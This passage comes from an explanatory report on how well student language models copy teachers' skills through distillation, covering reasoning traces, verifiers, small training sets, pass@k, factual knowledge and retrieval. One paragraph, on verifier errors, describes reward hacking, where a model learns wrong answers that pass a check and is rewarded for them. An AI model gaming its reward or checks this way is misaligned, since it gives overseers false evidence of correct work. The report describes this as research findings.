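| Half of all digits random | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | −424% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 | 67% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 16% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 | −38% |
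| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 | −79% |

The student trained on traces with wrong answers scored 3.2 points lower than the one trained on correct traces, which Li and colleagues describe as a small loss. It is small relative to the student's total score, but it is about a quarter of the gain from training on correct traces. Most of the loss comes from AIME, where the student trained on correct traces solved 12 of the 30 problems and the one trained on wrong answers solved 9. Without AIME, the student trained on wrong answers kept 88% of the gain. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but a student that never saw a correct final answer clearly still got most of the gain.

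Shuffling all the steps hurt performance far more, leaving the student with only 16% of the gain, or 4% when AIME is excluded. The shuffled traces contained the same sentences as the originals, and the final solution after each trace was intact. Students trained on them still wrote long answers full of words like "Alternatively" and "Wait", and over 92% of their responses began with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. They had learned the phrases used for checking and changing approach, but not when to use them.

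When Li and colleagues deleted the traces and trained the student on only the correct written solutions, it scored nearly five points lower than before training. Long traces that ended in wrong answers did help. Such a trace may still contain hundreds of sound steps, and it shows how to try an approach, test it and abandon it. The problems the teacher gets wrong are probably also harder, which may make their traces more instructive.

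Errors do matter once there are enough of them. When every digit in the traces was random, the traces contained no valid arithmetic, and the student lost nearly all its mathematical ability. These experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show how well a student would learn from programs that fail their tests. The closest evidence is from *OpenThoughts*, where filtering answers had no clear benefit in code and lowered scores in mathematics.

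### When checking makes a difference

Filtering should help more when the teacher is weak, because a weak teacher's wrong answers contain fewer sound steps. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme case in which each model was its own teacher. Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion weights, solved 41.9% of a sample of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. It solved 52.5% after training on 2,000 of its own solutions that had passed a check, and 45.1% after training on 2,000 unchecked ones. Checking accounted for about 7 of the 11 points gained. Some of this may come from better formatting, since the test accepted only answers in the exact format of the reference, and a filter that applies the same rule also selects for that format.

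For school mathematics, a verifier can replace a moderately better teacher. When the small model trained on 2,000 checked solutions from Gemma-2-9B, which solved 66.4% of the problems itself, it reached 54.0%, only 1.5 points more than when it trained on its own checked solutions. After four rounds of writing solutions, checking them and training on the correct ones, the small model reached 57.6% without a teacher.

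In competitive programming, the check made no visible difference in the first round. The same small model solved 0.90% of contest problems before training, 0.84% after training on its own checked programs and 0.85% after training on unchecked ones. A check can only select from the programs a model produces, and this model seldom produced a correct one. The larger Gemma model rose from 5.1% to 7.9% over three rounds of training on checked programs.

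A verifier's mistakes also do more damage in reinforcement learning than in distillation. If a wrong solution slips into a distillation dataset, the student sees one flawed example among thousands, most of which still show sound methods. In reinforcement learning, the student learns only from the reward. If it finds a kind of wrong answer that passes the check, it gets rewarded for that answer and produces it more and more often, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen when a trained model supplied the rewards, so it used only fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, which have no such rules, it used trained reward models, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training risked reward hacking.

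Checking therefore adds little to the first round of copying from a strong teacher, at least in mathematics. It helps more before and after that round. Verifiers helped DeepSeek build a teacher whose traces were worth copying, and they let a student keep improving once it has learned what it can from those traces. This weakens the idea that mathematics is easy to copy because a machine can check the answers. A subject without a verifier could be just as easy to copy if someone had managed to train a good teacher in it and the teacher's text showed how it solved problems.

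## How much of the copied skill did the student already have?

A student might learn mathematics and code quickly because pretraining has already taught it a lot of both. Ye, Huang and colleagues point out in *LIMO* (2025) that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. A few worked solutions may therefore bring out a skill the student already has instead of teaching it a new one. If so, mathematics would be easy to copy mainly because of the student's pretraining, and a student pretrained on less mathematics should gain much less from the same examples.

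### One try and sixty-four tries

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 5% of its tries. In 64 independent tries, it has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving the problem at least once. After training on worked solutions, it solves the same problem on 80% of its tries. If a test allows only one try, its success rate rises from 5% to 80%, which looks like a new capability. With 64 tries, the rate rises only from 96% to nearly 100%, because training just made the model use an approach more often that it already used occasionally.

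A model that averages 5% on a test may have a small chance of solving each problem, or it may always solve the same few and never the rest. A researcher can find out which is true by testing the model many times on each problem.

Researchers call the many-samples score pass@k, where k is the number of tries. If the model's chance of solving problem i on one try is pᵢ, then

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all the problems.

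With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the ranking of two models depends on k. The first model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third problem 0.3% of the time, while the second solves each of the three 50% of the time. The first has higher accuracy, 60% against 50%, but with 256 tries it scores about 85% and the second scores 100%.

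Yue, Chen and colleagues applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The trained models did better on a single try, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. Reinforcement learning had mostly increased the frequency of solutions the base models could already produce, and had made some rare ones rarer.

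By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student, trained on about 800,000 samples, did better than its base model at every number of tries. It seems to have gained something the base model did not have.

### Disputes about the test

The more tries a model gets, the more likely it is to guess a correct answer by luck. A model that picked its AIME answers at random would have a 6% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 64 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems on fewer than 5% of its tries at each, and it wrote at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six problems, not counting one unclear case. Lucky guesses thus explain little of the result. The pattern was similar in programming, where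 a wrong program seldom passes a full set of tests.

The choice of k, the number of tries, is harder to defend. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough tries it would solve any problem. If a model fails 256 times in a row, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of success on each try is below about 1.2%. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will usually fail such a test, even though training might only be bringing out a skill it already has.

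Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning itself really extends a base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies that found that it does, either by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer or by training for longer under careful control.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a model can improve in ways its many-samples score doesn't show. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions, its score on MATH-500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct solutions from a copy that had undergone reinforcement learning, it reached 74.2%. Yet the two models that produced the solutions had almost the same many-samples score, 97.2% and 97.0% at 256 tries. Bringing out a skill therefore takes more than training a model on its own correct answers.

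### A thousand examples or fewer

In 2025, three groups reported large gains in mathematics from very small training sets. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Ye and colleagues used 817 solutions from several models and from human experts, so their work was only partly distillation. *Beyond Scaling Law* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presented a framework for choosing about 800 examples. All three groups trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but Wu and colleagues did so only in a side experiment, with 1,000 traces from QwQ-32B.

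| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 1,000 examples | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 | 49.0 → 56.6 |
| Ye and colleagues, 817 examples | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 | 48.0 → 66.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, 1,000 examples | 17.5 → 67.5 | 81.0 → 92.8 | 48.5 → 63.6 |

The starting scores on AIME differ by 10 points even though the model is the same. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues tested the model once on each, while the other groups averaged over 16 tries. The size of any one gain is therefore uncertain, but all three are large.

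Muennighoff and colleagues' student scored 50.0% on AIME, recovering 70% of the gap to its teacher, which scored 60.0%. Their headline figure of 56.7% includes a technique that controls how long the student reasons during the test, for instance by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise stop, so the 50.0% is the better measure of what the student learned from the traces. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such models comes largely from cutting the reasoning short at the lower settings.

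Training on all 59,000 traces in the original collection brought no clear improvement over training on the 1,000 chosen ones, nearly half of which had wrong answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that after distillation on a few examples, a student more often tried a problem from several angles and kept track of its own reasoning, which may be the kind of skill a small set of traces activates. The student also did better than a copy of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning.

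But the choice of examples mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 traces at random from their collection, the student scored 36.7% on AIME. When they picked only for variety of topic, it scored 26.7%, no better than before training. Their best set also favoured long traces and left out questions the student could already solve. Ye and colleagues chose their problems from tens of millions and then graded solutions for quality. Training on the best solutions to 500 problems instead of the worst raised the AIME score by about 15 points. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much work, or information, went into the training set.

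In the main experiment behind the 800-example result, Wu and colleagues started with DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, which had already trained on 800,000 samples. Training it on about 800 more, divided between mathematics and code, raised its AIME 2024 score from 65.6% to 83.5% and its score on hard programming problems from 10.4% to 30.9%. These are impressive gains for a reasoning model, but they are weak evidence of how many examples an ordinary model needs. The three groups reported no other programming results, so the evidence that a thousand examples are enough comes almost entirely from mathematics.

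### The same examples on other base models

The most direct evidence that prior ability matters comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 solutions. It has the same size and design as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its developer pretrained it on less mathematics and code, of lower quality. After training on the solutions, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the newer one scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The older model gained at most 10 points on AIME, since it can't have started below zero, while the newer one gained about 41. This is a single pair of models, and their developer may also have tuned them differently after pretraining, but a fourfold difference in gains from identical examples is hard to explain without considering what the models had already learned.

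Wu and colleagues repeated their side experiment with phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft. It started at 17.9% on AIME 2024, almost the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and reached 50.6%, 17 points below the Qwen model's final score. The gain is therefore not limited to Qwen models. The result also suggests that a model's single-try score poorly predicts how much it can improve, although phi-4's smaller size could also explain the difference.

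A base model's hidden ability could also be partly memory, if test questions and their answers leaked into its pretraining data. It is common and legitimate for a model to have seen similar questions. *RLKD* (2025), for example, notes that the developer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fine-tuned it on the training questions that accompany MATH-500, not on the test questions. Problems newer than the model provide a better check for leaks. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before the AIME 2025 contest. Wu and colleagues' Qwen student gained 51.0 points on AIME 2025 and 50.0 on AIME 2024. If remembered answers had produced much of the gain, it should have been larger on the older contest. Ye and colleagues also tested their student on recent Chinese exams. Its score on the 2024 Chinese High School Mathematics League rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although its training set had no Chinese problems. Leaks could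 still have inflated scores on MATH-500, which is older and widely copied, but they don't explain the main result.

### When a simpler teacher is better

If students mostly draw on skills they already have, a weaker student may be unable to learn from advanced solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion weights with those from one with 3 billion. The table gives the difference, in points, in each student's average score on five mathematics tests. A negative number means the student did better with the shorter solutions or the smaller teacher.

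| Student | Long traces instead of short solutions | Larger teacher instead of smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.6 | +1.6 |
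| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Every student with 3 billion weights or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, and every larger one did better when trained on long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The pattern is weaker for teacher size. Only the three smallest students learned more from the smaller teacher, and for two of them the difference was under 2 points.

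Small students can learn from some long traces if the traces are mixed with easier material. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen student with 3 billion weights on one part long traces to four parts short solutions, it averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% after training on short solutions alone and 40.3% after training on long traces alone.

Larger models usually have more prior knowledge, but Li and colleagues partly separated the two. The developer's mathematics-specialised version of the 1.5-billion-weight student lost less from long traces than the general version. DeepSeek's smallest student also started from a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model, and it did well on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 mostly long samples. A small model with the right background can evidently learn from long traces if it trains on far more than 7,500 of them.

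### How training on another model's answers can do harm

Small, well-chosen training sets seem to do little damage outside the trained subject. Ye and colleagues' student improved on all ten tests, including graduate-level science. Wu and colleagues' main student gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But their students sometimes got worse at part of a subject. After training on 1,000 programming traces from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's student improved on hard problems, but its score on easy ones fell from 88.4% to 80.4%.

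Larger sets did more harm in Ye and colleagues' comparison. When they trained the same Qwen model on 114,000 *OpenThoughts* examples, its AIME score rose to 50.2%, but its score on elementary mathematics in Chinese fell from 56.7% to 39.0% and its science score fell from 48.0% to 42.9%. The mixture of questions or the training settings, rather than the size of the set, could have caused the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues list another student with 32 billion weights that was trained on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and scored 58.1% on the same science test.

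A student can also get worse at mathematics without training on any mathematics. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained several students on other models' answers to everyday requests. The students kept most of their ability to follow instructions and answer multiple-choice questions, but some did much worse on competition problems, which require long reasoning. Imitating a weak teacher can't be the whole cause, because Qwen students also lost ability when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models.

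The most likely explanation is that the student copies the teacher's way of writing out its reasoning but reasons badly in that style. When researchers briefly trained the affected students on everyday answers the students had written before the change, most of the lost ability usually came back. Those answers are very unlikely to have retaught them competition mathematics. In another run, the training set marked the teacher's answers with one label and the student's own with another, and the student later did worse only under the teacher's label. Allowing up to 64 tries per problem also narrowed, but did not close, the gap between the original and altered students. Most of the ability was therefore still there, though one large Llama student did not fully recover when training had changed all its weights.

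Brief training can therefore hide a skill as well as bring one out. This makes copying harder to measure, because a student may learn something from its teacher but lose as much through the change of style. The student in Jiang's *DistillGuard* may be an example. It was already strong in mathematics and code, and it finished slightly below its starting scores, though the losses were small enough to be due to chance.

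### Separating the student's background from the subject

Kim and colleagues came closest to isolating what the student could already do. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 256 tries at each of 7,500 training problems, discarded the problems it never solved, and trained it on QwQ-32B's correct solutions to the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the original model caught up when given enough tries at each problem. They also tested DeepSeek's student, which was trained from the same base model on 800,000 samples. It solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 tries. The base model solved 56.7%, and did no better with 512 tries.

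The evidence from Kim and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that distillation extends what a student can do only when it brings in new knowledge. The base model had solved 97% of the training problems at least once, so discarding the unsolved ones removed only about 200 problems. The two students differed much more in the number of samples, the difficulty of the questions and the teacher, and any of these might explain the result. The result does match the rest of the evidence in that a modest set of solutions to familiar problems mostly brings out existing ability, while a very large and varied set can add to it.

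Prior ability therefore explains much of why a thousand traces can greatly improve a recent model's mathematics. It also fits the 2023 finding that a better base model helped models imitate ChatGPT more than extra conversations did. It is less convincing as an explanation of why some domains are easier to copy than others. Base models were also trained on vast amounts of encyclopedic text, yet broad factual knowledge is among the hardest things to copy, so heavy exposure to a subject can't be enough to make it easy to copy.

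To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the student's pretraining data while keeping everything else the same. They could pretrain two small models of the same design, one on a corpus with plenty of mathematics and little chemistry, and the other on the reverse. They would then train both models in both subjects, using equal numbers of fully worked solutions from the same teacher. Before and after this training, they would score each model on a single try and on many samples per problem. If each model learned faster in the subject that was more common in its pretraining data, prior ability would be the main cause of the difference. If both learned mathematics faster, the cause would lie in the subject or in what its solutions reveal.

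## Why does factual knowledge resist copying?

Factual knowledge is hard to copy because learning one isolated fact does little to help a student recall another. A student that has learned to count the multiples of 3 or 5 can use the same method to count the multiples of 4 or 7, so any worked solution in a mathematics training set may help with any test question. But learning that one university opened in 1937 doesn't tell the student when the next one opened, so each factual example helps mostly with the question it answers.

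Heavy pretraining on encyclopedic text doesn't make facts easy to copy. It teaches a model the facts in that text, but knowing those facts does little to help the model learn the ones it missed.

### Counting the responses

Suppose a teacher knows a million unrelated facts that the student lacks, and fits 20 of them into each response. Copying them all takes at least 1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000 responses, even if the teacher never repeats a fact. If each response instead contained 20 facts picked at random from the million, 50,000 responses would cover only about 63% of them. Covering 99% would take about 230,000 responses, and covering all of them would take about 720,000.

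A real teacher model probably does worse than one that picks facts at random, because it favours well-known facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) built a test of 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, and had GPT-5 write some of the candidates. Whatever difficulty Li asked for, about 82% of GPT-5's questions fell into the two easiest levels, which hold facts that a model with under 8 billion weights can recall. To find harder questions, Li had to start from outside sources, such as the public database Wikidata. A trainer who does not know which obscure facts to ask about would have the same trouble.

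The student must also train on each fact many times. The trainer can reuse the same responses, so repetition takes more computing time but no extra queries. If each fact takes 25 tokens, a million facts take 25 million tokens, and 100 passes through them take 2.5 billion.

Li's results show how much repetition matters, and that the particular fact itself must be repeated. For 39 prominent entities in Wikidata, such as famous bridges and universities, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For obscure entities the figures were much closer, at 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened.

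### How much a student can hold

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2025 that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on invented facts, and the estimate assumes that each fact is shown to the model about 1,000 times during training. The capacity was about half as large with 100 exposures. Li cites a later estimate of closer to 3.6 bits per parameter.

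If a founding year could equally be any of 500 years, specifying it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A million such facts take 9 million bits, and at 2 bits per weight, storing them needs about 4.5 million weights, less than 0.1% of a student with 7 billion weights. The student therefore has plenty of room for a million facts, and the difficulty lies in asking the teacher for them and repeating them in training.

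A small student doesn't have room for everything a large teacher knows. At 2 bits per weight, a teacher with a trillion weights could hold up to 2 trillion bits. A student with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, or 0.7% as much, even if it stored nothing else. According to other research that Li cites, memorizing all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

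Li used this limit to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. On 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the score on the factual test closely followed

score = a · log₁₀(number of weights) + b,

where a is about 15.9 percentage points. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Running the formula backwards turns a score into a size, so a model that scores 10 points below another should be about 10^(10/15.9), or 4.3, times smaller. The method is rough, with an error of about three times in either direction. It puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion weights, but anything from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion is plausible. It also underestimates models that often decline to answer, which is Li's explanation for why Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be about a quarter of the size of Claude Opus 4.5.

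Better training made small models much better at reasoning but added hardly any factual knowledge. Across 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, the factual score rose by about a tenth of a point per month at a given size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, rose by about two points per month.

This is indirect evidence about distillation. Developers probably trained many of the newer small models partly on larger models' answers, so if distillation transferred facts easily, those models should contain more facts for their size. But Li did not separate distilled models from the rest. Developers who distil have also mostly used mathematics and code questions, so they may never have tried to transfer many facts.

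Reasoning at length also does little for obscure facts. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning step before the answer. Reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, mostly on questions of middling difficulty, and didn't help with the most obscure ones. It can help a model recall something it has stored, but the model can't work out a company's founding year if it never learned it. For the same reason, the teacher's reasoning traces, which are so useful in mathematics, add little to its answers about isolated facts.

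### How new facts can lead to false answers

Training on facts that a student doesn't know can also make it less truthful. Suppose that when asked what year a university opened, a student says "I don't know" 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of 500 plausible years at random. It gives the teacher's answer, 1937, a probability of 0.04%, so the training penalty is 7.8. If the student stops saying "I don't know" and always guesses a year, still at random, the probability rises to 0.2% and the penalty falls to 6.2.

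Learning to guess lowers the student's penalty on every example of this kind, while learning the link between this university and 1937 lowers it on only one. The student should therefore learn the habit of guessing first, much as it learns a format, and apply it to questions whose answers it never saw.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found this kind of harm in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). When they fine-tuned a model on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts, it learned the unfamiliar ones more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage.

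Results from later models suggest that developers can control how often a model guesses. For the hardest questions, Li measured how often models that failed to answer correctly gave a false answer instead of declining. The rate was 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 but only 3% to 4% for the smallest versions of GPT-5.

A student model can't learn when to decline a question just by copying a cautious teacher's text, because the teacher declines when the teacher itself lacks the answer. A smaller student lacks many more facts, so it should decline more often. If it learns to answer whenever its teacher would, it will have to guess when asked about facts that only the teacher has.

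A student may also pick up its teacher's errors. Li found that unrelated models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. But when Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and any of four models from other developers both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 36% to 50% of the time. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on several models' outputs. The evidence is circumstantial, but if Li is right, students do learn particular facts from their teachers' text, including false ones.

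### Private signals about facts

A model's internal activity contains some information about whether its answer will be right, and for factual questions, part of that information is specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One classifier used the model's own internal activity as it processed the question, and others used a different model's activity on the same question. If the model's activity contained such model-specific information, the first classifier should have predicted more accurately.

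On the full tests, a classifier reading a model's own signs of success had no consistent advantage over one reading another model's. But the three models in the main experiment, which had between 7 and 9 billion weights, got mostly the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A classifier could therefore predict one model's success by reading signs of another's, so Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

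On those questions, a model's own activity predicted its factual answers about 5% better than the other model's activity did. The advantage appeared in all nine combinations of target model and factual test. In mathematics, the other model's activity worked about as well, probably because the same problems are hard for all models of similar ability, while the facts a model has stored depend on its own training.

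A student trained on text has no access to its teacher's internal activity. Even if it had access, a signal about which facts the teacher has stored would be a poor guide to what the student knows. But the advantage Ashuach and colleagues found is modest, and they did not study distillation, so this explains at most a small part of why students guess.

### Facts about code

Programming is among the easier domains to copy, yet it contains many facts that a student cannot work out. A good programmer can devise a sorting method from general principles, but has to remember or look up that Android calls the method onRestart() when a stopped screen starts again. *CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests such facts with about 1,500 questions, in English and Chinese, on programming languages, libraries, databases and other tools. The answers come from documentation, and people verified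 them. The score balances the share of all questions a model answers correctly against the share of its attempted answers that are correct.

GPT-5 scored highest on the English questions, with 62.9. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which is specialised for programming, scored 33.9, only 1.6 points more than the general model of the same size and family. In this pair, greater skill at writing programs came with little extra factual knowledge about programming.

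Yang and colleagues then tried to teach the specialised model more of these facts. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote 66 million questions and answers from web documents about programming, and a language model checked them against the documents. Fine-tuning on these pairs raised the English score from 33.9 to 39.2, and reinforcement learning raised it to 42.3. In *OpenThoughts*, by contrast, 1.2 million worked examples more than doubled a smaller student's average on programming tests. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the model trained on facts gained far less from 55 times as many examples.

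The facts in this experiment came from the documents, and DeepSeek-V3.1 only rewrote them as questions and answers. That is probably why the student could score higher than DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 40.5. When documents are available, trainers have little reason to rely on the teacher model's knowledge for facts.

### Do distilled reasoning models know less?

Distillation for reasoning may even reduce how many facts a student can state. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models of similar size list what they knew about deep learning, machine-learning systems and probabilistic methods. DeepSeek-V3.1 then judged which of their statements were real knowledge. In deep learning, 77.1% of the statements from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight student passed, compared with 86.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 89.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers report that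 the student also underperformed in the other two subjects, and suggest that distillation for reasoning reduced its specialist knowledge.

However, the judge rejected statements that were vague, incomplete or off the subject, so the accuracy figure does not measure truth. A model that writes in fragments would score badly even if it made no errors. The student's list also had broader coverage than the Llama model's in all three subjects.

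The comparison also uses the wrong starting model. The researchers compared the student with Qwen-2.5-7B, but DeepSeek trained it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics. The maths version may have known less than Qwen-2.5-7B about other subjects before distillation began.

The CodeSimpleQA scores help test that explanation because they include students that DeepSeek trained from general models. The table compares the scores of four DeepSeek students on the English questions with those of the instruction-tuned models of the same size and family.

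| Model family and size | Student's starting point | Instruction-tuned model | DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | Mathematics model | 23.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | General model | 24.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | General model | 27.2 | 23.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | General model | 32.3 | 27.2 |

The student that began as a mathematics model had the largest deficit, 11 points, so its starting point probably explains part of the difference. But the students that began as general models were also 4 to 9 points behind, so the starting point can't explain all of it. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 46.2, so none of the four students visibly gained from its greater knowledge on this test.

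This comparison is also imperfect because DeepSeek trained these students from models that had not yet been through instruction tuning, which may itself improve short factual answers. Some of the knowledge may still be there but be harder to bring out, as with students that lost mathematical ability after learning another model's style. The scores are therefore good evidence that reasoning traces did not teach these students many facts about programming, but weaker evidence that the traces erased any.

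### When knowledge seems to carry over

Other tests that require knowledge do show large gains from distillation. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and answers on many subjects, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random samples of different sizes. They tested it on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two large sets of questions from many academic fields.

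| Training examples | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| 10,000 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| 100,000 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
| 500,000 | 61.9 | 31.3 |

These results contrast with the flat scores on Humanity's Last Exam in *OpenThoughts*, but they don't show that factual knowledge is easy to copy. The first 1,000 examples produced 63% of the total gain on MMLU-Pro and 57% on SuperGPQA. The two tests have more than 38,000 questions between them, and a thousand responses can contain only a small part of the facts needed to answer them. Most of the early gain must therefore come from the student making better use of what it already knew, for example by working through the options before choosing one.

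Another result also suggests that the student was not mainly collecting facts, since wider coverage of subjects should then have helped it. When the researchers spread 10,000 questions evenly across broad subjects, the student scored 55.9 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 57.8 for a random sample. The subject labels were coarse, though, which weakens this evidence. Choosing examples for their variety of reasoning strategies produced a score of 58.2, slightly better than random choice.

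The slower gains after the first thousand examples may include some new facts. On MMLU-Pro, the student gained 5.3 points between 1,000 and 500,000 examples. On SuperGPQA, it had almost stopped improving by 100,000 random examples, although a more selective set of 500,000 raised its score to 33.0. A student from the Qwen family instead improved on SuperGPQA, from 32.8 to 35.2, between 100,000 and 500,000 random examples, while its MMLU-Pro score slipped from 62.7 to 62.3. Both tests mix knowledge with reasoning, so the scores can't be used to tell which of the two improved.

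DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight Llama student scored 56.2 on MMLU-Pro, where it could reason its way towards one of the listed options. That was 8.5 points above the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the English questions in CodeSimpleQA, where it had to produce a particular fact, it scored 8.8 points below the same model.

### Targeting a narrow field

The number of facts matters much less when a trainer wants only a small share of them. At 20 facts per response, as few as 250 responses could cover a specialist subject with 5,000 key facts, and the trainer could list the topics in advance to avoid most of the repetition. In 2023, targeted questions also raised the factual scores of models trained to imitate ChatGPT, though perhaps partly by teaching them to answer briefly.

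In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how specialist ability passes to a student model in chemistry, physics and multilingual tasks. They made specialists by training Qwen3-8B on questions and correct answers, without worked reasoning. Each specialist then wrote out its reasoning on questions from its field, and the researchers trained a student on these responses.

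The students had much the same strengths and weaknesses as their specialists. Across 27 evaluations of nine specialist-student pairs, the rank correlation between the specialists' and students' results was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. When a specialist had improved in its own field but lost general ability, its student tended to show the same imbalance. Limiting how far the specialist could move from the original model preserved more general ability in both, but somewhat reduced their specialist skill.

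This is good evidence that a trainer can pass on a narrow specialism through text, but weaker evidence about copying facts from a stronger model. In the main experiment, the specialist and the student both began as Qwen3-8B, so the specialist was no larger than the student. The researchers also had the correct answers from the start and discarded every response that didn't match. A trainer without those answers could not have filtered out the specialist's mistakes this way.

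Even with a million facts, the training method is part of the obstacle. In Tang and Yang's experiment, a different training formula restored much of the missing factual learning.

### Looking facts up

A student doesn't have to store a fact if it can look it up. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and adds it to the model's prompt. CodeSimpleQA reports that a system with retrieval scored 71 on a sample of 100 older questions, while the paper's own model, trained on 66 million questions and answers, scored 42. On 100 questions about material from after 2024, the scores were 68 and 24.

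The samples are small, and retrieval works only as well as the documents it searches. The gap is still very large, particularly on material newer than the model's training data. Someone building a rival to a large model may therefore be able to make up for much of a student's missing knowledge with a good search tool, without any copying. The student then has to learn how to search and how to judge what it finds, but that skill applies to many questions, unlike a single fact such as a founding year.

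## Why are long tasks and matters of judgement harder to copy?

A student that looks facts up has to choose a search, read the results and decide what to do next. Each step depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Repairing software and booking a trip on a website work the same way. An agent is a model that carries out such tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, and a run is the record of one attempt.

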